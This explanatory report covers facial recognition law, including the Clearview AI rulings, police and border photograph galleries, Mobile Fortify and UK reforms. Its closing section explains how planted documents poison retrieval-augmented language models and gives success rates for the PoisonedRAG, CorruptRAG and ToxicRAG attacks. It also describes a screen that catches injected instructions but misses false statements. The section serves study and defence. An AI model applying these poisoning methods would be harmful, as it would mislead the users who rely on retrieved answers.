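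The First-tier Tribunal, which heard Clearview's appeal, accepted that Clearview's clients monitor people and that Clearview's work relates to this monitoring. But in October 2023 it cancelled the penalty, ruling that work for foreign police and security agencies falls outside the regulation. The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 a three-judge panel of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision.

The judges first had to decide what counts as "monitoring" by a private company. Clearview argued that monitoring requires someone to watch or analyse, while its software only sorts faces and none of its staff can see the data. The lower tribunal had agreed that sorting embeddings is a mathematical exercise that in itself reveals nothing about a person's behaviour.

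The Upper Tribunal answered with the example of a hotel that records its lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it made the recording so that somebody could. On the sorting, the tribunal reasoned that anyone who wants to monitor people will organise the material by person rather than by type of behaviour. The judges reviewed the pictures Clearview held of one man. They showed him drinking, performing music, holding a large quantity of dollar bills, carrying a handgun and, at different times, with the same child. They also included more than one police mugshot. All of this was searchable before any client had uploaded a picture of his face.

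The panel concluded that automatic collection, sorting and storage amount to monitoring when a company does them with a view to later profiling, even by somebody else. This is a broad reading, and it depends heavily on the company's purpose. Without that requirement, any public archive of dated photographs might count as monitoring everyone in it. The judges accepted that gathering data about behaviour is probably not enough on its own, and relied on Clearview's further processing and intended use of the data. It is less clear how they would treat a general search engine, which gathers similar material for a wider purpose.

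As an alternative ground, the Upper Tribunal held that even if only the clients monitor people, Clearview's processing is "related to" that monitoring. Clearview objected that it cannot know how a client uses the results, but the tribunal pointed to the company's own marketing, which promoted the service as a way to learn about people as well as to identify them. The evidence that any British resident had ever appeared in a client's results was weaker. Clearview's witness spoke only of possibilities, and the lower tribunal inferred from the size of the gallery and the international nature of crime that British residents had more likely than not appeared. The Upper Tribunal held that the lower tribunal was entitled to draw that inference.

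The other main dispute was whether a private firm shares the exemption of the states it serves. Everyone agreed that the regulation does not bind foreign governments. Clearview argued that when a foreign police force uploads a photograph, the company's work merges with the force's, so regulating the company would indirectly regulate the foreign state. It did not claim to be a government or to act as the agent of one.

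The judges rejected Clearview's argument for three reasons. First, the exemption Clearview relied on, for activities "outside the scope of Union law", only divides powers between the EU and its member states. Second, the company and its client do separate jobs, one after the other, as in any sale of an electronic service. Third, most of what troubled the regulator happens before a client is involved, when the crawlers collect the pictures and the software stores them. Having a state as a customer gives no immunity to a company that sells its services independently.

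The decision established only that the ICO had the power to impose the fine, although some headlines reported that the fine was back. The panel sent the case to a new First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the penalty was proportionate. In December 2025 Clearview obtained permission to appeal before the new tribunal hears the case, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

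The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the grounds as described by Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. Clearview disputes that it monitors anyone, that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and that the regulation covers services to foreign states. According to the charity, Clearview loses if the court finds that it monitors people itself, and otherwise still has to win on one of the other two points. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

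### The EU's ban on untargeted scraping

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or from security cameras. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The method of collection is enough to establish a violation, so a regulator doesn't have to examine consent or legal basis.

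The ban leaves several gaps. It applies only to "untargeted" scraping, which excludes a search for pictures of one person or of a group defined in advance. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it also does not cover voices, scraping that involves no AI, or collections of faces that serve only to train a model and identify nobody. The act as a whole exempts military and national security uses. The ban covers only creating or expanding a database, so a police force that merely searches a finished one does not obviously breach it, although data protection law may still forbid the search. The article also does not require anyone to delete an existing gallery.

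For Clearview, the territorial limit probably matters most. The AI Act applies to companies that supply systems in the EU, to users based there, and to foreign systems whose output someone uses there. If Clearview collects a photograph of a woman in France from a server in California and shows it to police in Brazil, none of these conditions seems to be met. The GDPR can still apply because she is in the EU. The new ban may therefore deter European start-ups from copying Clearview but add few restrictions on Clearview itself.

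### What Illinois achieved

Courts in the United States can reach Clearview because it has its headquarters in New York, but they mostly lack a suitable law. The exception is Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 requires private companies to obtain consent before they collect face scans. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose.

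The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA. Clearview also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out and to deny the state's agencies and police access to the database for five years.

A separate set of class actions sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in the gallery. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, according to an estimate the trial court accepted. Paying $1,000 each to 225,000 successful claimants, a number equal to less than 2% of the population of Illinois, would have used up that entire value. A retired judge who mediated between the parties said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

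The parties therefore agreed that the class would receive the value of 23% of the company, about $51.75 million at that estimate, if Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake to someone else or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten times, and each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five times, as much as a claimant from anywhere else. The settlement did not place any new limits on what Clearview does.

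Two people from the one-share group objected, with the support of several states. They argued that the deal would tie the victims' compensation to the growth of the business they were suing to stop. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented them, also complained that they might give up their claims and get nothing in exchange. The states said that if the court did not order Clearview to stop, it should at least require an opt-out for everyone in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

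The regional appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, threw out the settlement in July 2026, but not because of these arguments. Writing for the court, Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with payment in the form of a stake. He also accepted that a fair settlement could leave the business alone, because the ACLU had already obtained the main restriction and the claims from outside Illinois were speculative. The objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. He thought legislators should decide whether such a business should exist.

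The problem with the split was that nobody had negotiated solely for the people who were to receive one share. Every share that went to someone in Illinois left less for someone in Texas, yet everyone who approved the deal on behalf of the class came from one of the four favoured states. The ratios may have been reasonable, but the court had no way to tell. It also noted as a possible warning sign that all eight original representatives had refused the deal and that the lawyers had replaced them with four others.

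The parties can now negotiate a similar agreement with separate representation for the one-share group, reach a different one or go to trial. The class may have less bargaining power than before. In April 2026 the same court ruled that a 2024 amendment to BIPA also applies to cases that were already pending (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The amendment limits damages to one payment per person instead of one per scan.

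### The case for scraped galleries

Scraped galleries can identify people who appear in no official collection. In 2019 American investigators had pictures of a man abusing a child but did not know who he was. Clearview found him in the background of a stranger's Instagram photograph, standing behind a stall at a bodybuilding event in Las Vegas, as *The New York Times* reported in 2021. A court later sentenced him to 35 years in prison. A gallery of arrest photographs would have helped only if the police had arrested him before. Searches have also helped defendants. In Florida, a man accused of causing a fatal crash was cleared after his lawyers used Clearview to find the passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat.

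These cases are strong evidence that such searches can work but poor evidence of how often they do, because agencies and companies publicise their successes, and without a count of all searches nobody can compare those with the failures and false leads. The need to investigate child abuse also justifies less than Clearview offers. A legislature could allow searches for the gravest crimes, with a judge's permission, and forbid them for shoplifting. But even these limited searches would require collecting everyone's pictures, because investigators cannot know in advance whose face they will need. Anyone who accepts the Las Vegas search therefore has to accept a gallery made up almost entirely of innocent people, or explain how a narrower one would have contained that photograph.

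Defenders also point out that the pictures are public. Clearview did not hack anyone, and the Seventh Circuit gave this some weight when it judged the strength of the claims. Critics reply that a photograph on a public page used to be hard to find without knowing the person's name or where to look, whereas the gallery makes it possible to search by face alone. Many people, like the man at the stall, never published the picture they appear in, and Clearview keeps its copy after the owner takes down the original. Photographers may have their own complaint. Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* reports that Canada's Federal Court of Appeal revived a photographer's proposed class action over copyright in 2025.

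Clearview's most ambitious defence is that the First Amendment of the US Constitution protects the collection and analysis of public information, much as it protects a search engine. A state judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the ACLU's case on this ground in 2021, and a federal judge did the same in the class actions in 2022. They reasoned roughly that extracting a biometric identifier from a public photograph differs from looking at it, and that a state may regulate the extraction to protect privacy. The ACLU case settled, so it produced no appeal ruling on the question. In 2025, a court in Alberta, Canada, held that the province's consent rules for public online material restricted free expression too much, but it still upheld the order against Clearview because the company had no reasonable purpose for its collection.

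### What the remedies achieve

A lasting opt-out from Clearview's gallery requires the company to keep biometric data on the people who object to its doing so. Suppose a woman in Illinois opts out and Clearview deletes every picture of her. The next week a friend posts a new one, and a crawler copies it. The software can keep her out of the gallery only if it recognises her, and for that it needs an embedding of her face. If Clearview deletes the embedding too, as a strict deletion order would require, the next crawl puts her back in the gallery unless Clearview also stops collecting photographs.

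A lasting opt-out protects a person from false matches as well as protecting her privacy, because a search can't match someone who isn't in the gallery. But it helps only people who have heard of Clearview and take the trouble to opt out. The company once offered UK residents an opt-out but has since withdrawn it. Hamilton notes that in the United States, Clearview has extended the scheme beyond Illinois, or stopped doing business in a state, when a new privacy law required it. This suggests that a clear statute in the company's own country can change what it does.

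Regulators usually protect only residents of their own territory, but the gallery doesn't record where people live. After the ACLU settlement, Clearview blocked photographs whose embedded location data placed them in Illinois. It also stopped computing embeddings for images from servers with Illinois addresses and from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". The company estimates, however, that only about 2% of its images carry location data, because social media sites usually strip it out. The keywords are a crude substitute because they would exclude a tourist from Ohio whose picture is on a Chicago restaurant's website but keep a lifelong Chicagoan's Instagram photos.

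Clearview could filter pictures better by analysing the profile descriptions it collects, but it would then be profiling people more closely to protect them, and many pictures would still have no usable text. This difficulty explains why Clearview regards a British deletion order as a threat to its whole business, but it is a less convincing reason to cancel the order, since the company chose to collect the pictures without recording whose they were. The privacy commissioner of British Columbia took a middle course by ordering Clearview to use its best efforts to exclude people in the province. The province's Supreme Court upheld that order in 2024, partly because the measures in Illinois had shown that some filtering was possible.

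Since separation works badly, a regulator may do better to restrict searches than collection. A sales ban does not depend on identifying where anyone lives. It is also easier to check, because customers leave contracts and payments behind, whereas a crawler looks much like any other visitor to a website. Since the Illinois settlement at the latest, Clearview's only customers have been government agencies and their contractors, while its gallery has kept growing despite the European orders. This record seems to favour a sales ban, but the comparison is unfair because an American court can punish Clearview for breaking the settlement, and no European authority has comparable power over it. An American ban on collection might have worked equally well, but nobody has tried one.

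A sales ban also leaves the gallery in place. Thieves could steal it, a new owner could look for new markets, and government agencies that still have access can search it for any purpose the law allows. The ban binds only the company that signed it, so it does not affect PimEyes. Some of its terms also expire. The five-year bar on Illinois agencies and police ends in May 2027, and the gallery they could then search will be several times larger than when they lost access.

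## Which government photographs may police and border agencies search?

Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law that lists the government photographs police may search for an unknown face. Police access depends on state laws, agency policies and general privacy rules, and varies widely. An American immigration agent can use a phone app to photograph someone in the street and search for the face among photographs of people who have crossed the border. A British police officer with a similar app can search only arrest photographs. To search passport photographs, British police have to ask the Home Office, the interior ministry, which accepts requests only for serious crime, national security or the protection of life.

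### Why governments have these photographs

Arrest photographs are the only large official gallery that police built to identify suspects. Police in England and Wales already had more than 43,000 photographs by 1872, as the Home Office noted in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). Searching them with software changes the method and scale, but the purpose is still to identify suspects.

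Other galleries were created for different purposes. Driving licences carry a photograph so that an officer can check that the driver is the person named on the card. Passport and visa photographs let officials check travellers' identities in the same way, and help them notice when one person applies under two names. American police can nevertheless search licence photographs in many states. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that one FBI unit could search or request searches of more than 641 million photographs, including passport and visa photographs and licence photographs from 21 states.

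Border agencies also take their own photographs. At airports, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares each passenger's face with a small gallery of photographs of the people expected on the flight. Under its published rules for this system, CBP deletes new photographs of US citizens within 12 hours, while its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), may keep photographs of foreigners for up to 75 years.

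A watchlist differs from all of these collections because someone chooses each entry for the search. Police can therefore be asked to justify every name on it, whereas nobody could justify every name in a national collection of driving licences.

The change of purpose matters because it changes whose faces the software compares. When a border officer checks a woman against her own passport photograph, the software compares her with that photograph alone. If police search the whole passport gallery with a still from a shop camera, the software compares the person in the still with every passport holder, and any of them could be a false match. Passport holders had little choice about being in the gallery, because they had to supply a photograph to get a passport. Britain keeps passport data for 80 years, so a photograph taken at 20 could still be searchable when its owner is 100.

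There is a good argument for searching these galleries anyway. They contain many people whom police have never arrested, so the culprit is more likely to be in them, and passport photographs must meet quality standards. Many people in Britain also seem to accept these searches. In a survey by the British data protection regulator, which the Home Office cites, 72% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching immigration records, 68% with passports and 67% with driving licences.

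### Who can be falsely matched

When a gallery consists of arrest photographs, only people who have been arrested risk a false match. The National Academies explain that this produces inequality because police have more contact with residents of heavily patrolled areas and photograph more of them, and in the United States the pictures stay in the gallery even after an acquittal.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 10,000 residents each and the same amount of crime, but police have arrested and photographed 2,000 people in one and 400 in the other. If every photograph is equally likely to come up by mistake, residents of the first neighbourhood will be false matches five times as often. If courts convicted only 1,000 of the 2,000 and 300 of the 400, deleting the photographs of everyone else would halve the risk in the first neighbourhood and reduce the ratio between the two from 5 to about 3.3.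 Some inequality would remain because heavier policing also led to more convictions.

By 2024 the National Academies knew of six people in the United States who had been wrongfully arrested after a face search, and all six were Black. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, who spent 11 days in jail and later showed that he had been 30 miles from the crime. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the carjacker was not pregnant. The National Academies found it hard to attribute the pattern to chance. However, nobody has counted how many arrests involve face searches, so the error rate is unknown.

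The six cases do not show how much of the problem comes from the gallery. Higher false match rates for Black faces, bad photographs and careless investigation could all have contributed. In Robert Williams's case, the picture the software returned came from an expired driving licence. A gallery limited to arrest photographs would not have contained it.

Deleting photographs of people who were never convicted is a more cautious way to reduce the inequality than putting everyone in the gallery. It adds no one, although police would lose some true matches. A complete gallery of licence or passport photographs would end the advantage of people whom police have never arrested, and the person sought would more often be in the gallery. But it would also expose tens of millions more people to police searches, and a larger gallery contains more strangers who closely resemble the person sought. The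 software's false match rates would still differ between groups.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to identify people in the street. CBP developed it, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it in 2025. An agent photographs a face or fingertips, and the app sends the image to government systems. If the software finds a match, the agent sees details such as the person's name, date of birth and immigration records.

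Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found in federal records that the databases behind the DHS app contain more than 1.2 billion face images. Agents used the app on American protesters and on people they suspected of being in the country illegally. One gallery holds photographs from border crossings, and another holds photographs of people about whom the government has "derogatory information", an official term for adverse records. That standard is much looser than a warrant or a conviction, and outsiders cannot check who meets it.

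The app relies on the service that CBP built for airports, where a passenger at a gate has claimed an identity, the gallery may contain a few hundred people, and an officer can look at her passport if the software fails to recognise her. But a man whom agents stop in the street may have no documents with him, and the agents may detain him because of the app's result.

DHS says that the app uses a deliberately high threshold and searches only limited CBP immigration data, with no scraped pictures. This is compatible with Bloomberg's figure if each search covers a small part of what the databases hold, but the size of the gallery remains unclear. The threshold needed to limit false matches depends on that size, and "a high threshold" could describe very different settings. If a search covered 200 million people and the software compared each of them separately, keeping false matches below 1%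 for people who are not in the gallery would require a false match rate of about one in 20 billion. For a gallery of 200,000 people, one in 20 million would be enough.

The agencies have a reasonable case for some use of the app. The border photographs are the government's own records, and it collected them partly to enforce immigration law. A quick, correct match could also help a lawful resident who has left her papers at home. These arguments are strongest when the person's photograph is in the gallery and weakest for a citizen who has never given DHS one.

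A scan can add such a citizen to government records. According to an internal DHS document published by the news site 404 Media in 2025, the government keeps the photographs agents take with the app for 15 years, whether or not they match anyone, and people cannot decline to be scanned. At an airport, CBP would delete a citizen's photograph within 12 hours. If the agencies later search the stored street photographs, those photographs will form a new gallery of people whom agents chose to stop.

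The document was a privacy threshold analysis, an internal form that officials use to decide whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. DHS relied largely on reviews of its existing border systems instead of publishing a full assessment of the app before agents started using it. A review of airport checks can show how the software handles data, but not whether agents should use it on people who have not tried to cross a border. ICE reported in the department's 2025 list of AI systems that its assessment of the app's impact was unfinished, although agents had been using the app for months.

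The best-documented mismatch comes from court testimony in Oregon. Agents detained a woman after stopping a van of farm workers, and one agent photographed her with the app. It returned a name, but she did not react when they called her by it. A second photograph returned a different name. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that both names were wrong. Even without knowing who she was, agents could have treated the differing names as a warning, because at least one had to be wrong. One case can't show how often this happens, and DHS has not published an error rate for the app in the field.

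How agents use a match may matter more than the rate. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees DHS, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told his staff a match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He also said an agent could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted the match. A police department that treats matches as leads would require officers to take the birth certificate into account.

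Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operations, including its use of the app, which they alleged agents had used more than 100,000 times. In February, people who had observed and filmed agents in Maine brought a proposed class action, alleging that agents recorded their faces and number plates and threatened to list them as domestic terrorists. Neither case had gone to trial by the spring. Both challenge much more than the app, so a court could decide either without ruling on who may search border photographs.

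### The British approach

British police search custody images, the photographs they take after an arrest. The Home Office says they run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database to identify people in crime scene pictures. Even if only a fifth of these searches are for people whose photographs are not in the database, 60,000 searches a year can return only the wrong person or no match. The Home Office also credits searches of the database with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024.

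By the end of 2025, officers in two forces could also search custody images with a phone app, and the Metropolitan Police has run a pilot in London. The app lets officers check someone's identity without taking them to a police station. Like Mobile Fortify, it runs on an officer's phone, but it searches a much narrower gallery. If the person has never been arrested, a search that works correctly finds no match, and the officer has to identify them another way. South Wales Police, one of the two forces, says it does not keep photographs taken with the app, so a scan does not add anyone to the gallery.

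People in Britain are warier of the phone app than of searches after a crime. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, 36% said searches after a crime were always acceptable and 1% said they never were. For the phone app, the figures were 17% and 11%.

The British gallery is limited to photographs from arrests, but it includes people whom no court has convicted. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping these people's photographs was unlawful. Since a government review in 2017, they have been able to ask for deletion, and police should normally agree, but this helps only those who know they can ask. Stricter rules govern DNA and fingerprints. How long police may keep them depends on the outcome of the case and whether the offence is on a list of serious ones. An innocent person's fingerprints may therefore be deleted automatically while the photograph from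 the same arrest remains searchable.

#### Passport and immigration photographs

When custody images produce no match, police can ask the Home Office to search passport and immigration photographs. Home Office staff run the search. Under the published policy, they must be satisfied that the search is in the public interest, proportionate and likely to work, that police have exhausted less intrusive methods, and that the law allows them to share the result.

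These searches are rare but have increased. The campaign groups Privacy International and Big Brother Watch obtained figures showing 2 searches of passport photographs in 2020 and 417 in 2023. By comparison, police run 25,000 searches a month on their own database. One reason for the difference may be that police must ask another organisation for these searches. In its consultation, the Home Office raised the possibility of letting police search these galleries directly. It asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve requests, and who should review the records afterwards.

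Direct access would save time when someone is missing or in danger, but it would remove the Home Office's check on police requests. A Home Office employee has no case to solve and can refuse a weak request, whereas a senior officer in the same force may want the same result as the investigator. If police get direct access, requiring independent approval except in emergencies would preserve more of the present protection than internal approval would.

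#### The plans of November 2026

The government announced its decision on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statute for police and other public bodies, and a single independent regulator that will take over and extend the work of existing regulators. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that the regulator will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Software must pass independent tests for bias, and a statutory code of practice will set the detailed standards. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Police Reform Bill would put these plans into law in England and Wales.

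The announcement does not mention passport searches or how long police may keep custody images. It does restrict live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Police would have to believe that wanted people could be in the area, which limits where they put the cameras but not necessarily whom they put on the list. The announcement also reports that police used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, 7 of whom they arrested for breaches of orders or registration rules. Most of the 86 were apparently not wanted for anything, which suggests that the watchlist was not limited to wanted people.

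William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, replied on 17 November. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but said they did not explain how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, what powers and money the regulator will have, or which safeguards will be in the act rather than the code. The last point matters for galleries because a minister can usually change a code more easily than Parliament can change an act, so a limit on passport searches would be safer in the act. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, had recommended putting general rules and key safeguards in primary legislation and leaving detailed rules to secondary instruments.

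Immigration enforcement is also moving towards live searches. *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026) reports that a trial at the ferry port of Holyhead led to three arrests in nine days, and that the Home Office then planned to use cameras more widely to find people who have overstayed visas or returned after removal. Harkness adds that the Home Office withdrew its document on the legal basis a day after the press reported the plans. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the rules for these operations include watchlist safeguards and accuracy thresholds. British police phones search a narrower gallery than Mobile Fortify does, but Britain is beginning to use immigration records for searches in public places too.

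### Limits on the search

Limiting the source of photographs protects everyone outside the permitted gallery, whatever mistakes an investigator makes. The limit is also fairly easy to enforce, because an agency can refuse to connect its database. However, it does not protect people whose photographs are in the gallery. A retention limit helps some of them by removing their photographs after an acquittal or a fixed period, provided that they do not have to request the deletion.

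Limiting searches to certain offences reduces their number, but each permitted search still covers everyone in the gallery. The Home Office survey gives some support for such a limit, since 91% of respondents accepted retrospective searches for murder and 61% accepted them for antisocial behaviour. Requiring authorisation lets someone judge each case, but it is a weak safeguard if the approver sees only the investigator's side or never refuses.

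The EU's AI Act restricts searches by offence and also requires authorisation. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police may start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

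The rules for searches after the event are weaker. Police must seek approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. That exception seems to cover the most common search, in which investigators have a picture of an unknown thief and want a name. These rules are among the act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have longer to bring older systems into line.

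The AI Act also contains little about galleries. Under one recital, the reference database should be "appropriate" for each use, but recitals explain the law and are not binding by themselves. Another recital leaves officers free to identify someone in front of them who refuses or is unable to prove their identity. A European agency might therefore be able to use an app like Mobile Fortify without breaking the AI Act, though it would still need a basis in national law and have to follow data protection rules.

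### Limits on what a match may prove

Many American police departments allow any face search their software can perform but require investigators to treat the result only as a lead. The second rule protects everyone whose photograph is in a searchable collection, including people whose photographs police could still search if the sources were limited. But the protection depends on what the investigator does next, and a case in Kentucky shows how it can fail.

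Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after a face search pointed to him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint says that when he was arrested, department policy did not allow a match alone to establish identity, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

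Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. On 6 November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, writing that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established rights. The judge saw good reason to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

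The ruling gives officers a personal reason to look for other evidence and to tell judges about the search. But it is an early decision by one trial court, and Osorio has yet to prove his account. ID Tech does not report which gallery produced the match, and the judge's reasoning did not depend on it. An arrest without other evidence would be equally unjustified whether the photograph came from a driving licence or an earlier arrest. The source would matter if Osorio argued instead that police should never have been able to search his picture.

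A department could try to satisfy the ruling by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness. Indiana's 2026 law restricts this step by requiring police to have other evidence before they put someone found through a face search in a photo lineup. The rule makes sense because the Notre Dame lineup experiment suggests that a witness's choice after a face search is weak confirmation.

How much the Indiana rule helps will depend on what counts as other evidence. Phone records that place the candidate at the scene are independent of his face. But thousands of people are the right height or live in the same city, and a large local gallery will contain many of them. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would apply a related limit one step later, when police apply for an arrest warrant. A judge would have to see evidence besides the face match before police could make the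 arrest.

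## How can planted documents change a language model's answers, and what stops them?

An attacker can change a language model's answers by planting a false document in the corpus it searches. In two experiments on simple retrieval-augmented systems, a single well-crafted document produced the answer the attacker wanted for more than 80% of the questions. Systems that search repeatedly resist these attacks better. The best filter cuts the attack's success rate to about 10% or less, but it fails as planted passages approach half of what the system retrieves. Limiting who can add documents avoids that problem, but few researchers have studied this approach.

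### The two conditions

Retrieval poisoning means placing content in a corpus so that a system retrieves it and changes its answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. Write *Q* for the question, *R* for the answer the attacker wants, *D* for the corpus and *P* for the planted passage. Let *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D*) be the *k* passages in *D* that are most similar to *Q*. The retrieval condition is that the planted passage is among these *k* once it is in the corpus:

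$$P\in E_k(Q;\,D\cup\{P\})$$

The generation condition is that the language model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the planted passage alone:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(Q,\{P\})=R$$

Suppose a user asks when a town museum opened. The true answer is 1931, but an attacker wants the system to answer 1951. The system retrieves the five passages most similar to the question, which before the attack have similarity scores of 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70. A planted passage that scores 0.69 has no effect, however persuasive it is, because the model never reads it. One that scores 0.76 meets the retrieval condition, because it takes fourth place and pushes out the passage that scored 0.70. It fails the generation condition if it only describes the building, but probably meets it if it gives 1951 as the opening year.

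Even then the attack may fail. The generation condition covers only the model's answer when it receives the planted passage alone, but in the attack the model also receives four genuine passages, three of which may give the answer as 1931. A passage that produces the attacker's answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside others, but it may not.

Zou and colleagues showed that neither condition is enough alone. They tested the attack on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia. When the planted passage only repeated the question, the system always retrieved it but gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. When they optimised the passage only for its effect on the model, the system never retrieved it and gave the attacker's answer for 2% of questions. Passages that met both conditions produced the attacker's answer for 97%.

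Poisoning a model's training data changes what the model learns. The attacker has to reach the data before training, and the effect can last until someone retrains the model. Retrieval poisoning doesn't require access to the training data. A planted passage can take effect as soon as the system indexes it, and it stops working when the operator removes it.

Indirect prompt injection also works through planted documents, but the planted text contains an instruction that the model follows as if its user had given it, whereas a poisoned passage can consist entirely of false statements. The two can overlap, since some poisoned passages also contain instructions.

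Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a language model to screen texts for attacks. The model caught 95% of the injected instructions but only 10% of the false statements. A screen that looks for suspicious commands will miss a passage that only gives the wrong year.

### From five planted texts to one

In the main experiment by Zou and colleagues, the corpus held 2,681,468 genuine passages. The attacker knew the exact questions but could not read the corpus or query the retriever or the language model. The team planted five texts for each of 100 questions. The retriever, a widely used open model called Contriever, passed the five passages closest to each question to Google's PaLM 2, which gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. Without an attack, the system answered 70% of these questions correctly.

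Five texts make up fewer than two in every million in that corpus, but this share hardly matters, because the retriever picks the closest passages however many others there are. With a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million passages, the attack still succeeded for 95% of the questions. Its success depends on what share of the passages the model reads are planted. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so on average 96% of what the model read was false. The experiment shows that an attacker can fill the list of retrieved passages. It is much weaker evidence of what a model does when its sources disagree, and the success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages.

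Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to one planted text per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, assumes that the attacker knows the true answer and dismisses it as outdated in the planted text. When the system used Contriever to retrieve five passages and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to answer, one version of the attack succeeded on 97 of 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and a version in more fluent prose succeeded on 95. With three other OpenAI models, the success rates ranged from 85% to 94%.

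A single text from the earlier PoisonedRAG attack was less effective. The system retrieved it 99% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer for only 69% of the questions. Nearly all of CorruptRAG's advantage must therefore come from how its text affects the model's answer once retrieved. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five did little to change CorruptRAG's success rate.

One reason may be that few of the other passages contradicted the planted one. The team checked the five passages retrieved for each of 50 questions without an attack, and for most questions fewer than three supported the true answer. So even when four of the five passages are genuine, only one or two may contradict the planted one.

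*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack that plants one text per question. The text gives a false account of how experts came to abandon the accepted answer. The attacker writes it without using the victim system's model or retriever. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded for 86% to 91% of questions, depending on the language model, and did at least as well as the best rival attack in the same tests.

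These results are less alarming because the corpus was tiny. For each test, the team indexed only 115 to 127 of the 2.7 million genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so almost half the collection was false. Only one or two genuine passages were relevant to each question. On another question set, MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time, though the questions also differed. The experiment is evidence that a false story can mislead small models, but not that the attack would work as well in a large corpus.

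| Attack | Planted texts per question | Genuine passages | Retriever | Language model | Success on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 2.7 million | Contriever | PaLM 2 | 97% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 2.7 million | Contriever | GPT-4o-mini | 95–97% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | 115–127 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Four small open models | 86–91% |

### Does a different design help?

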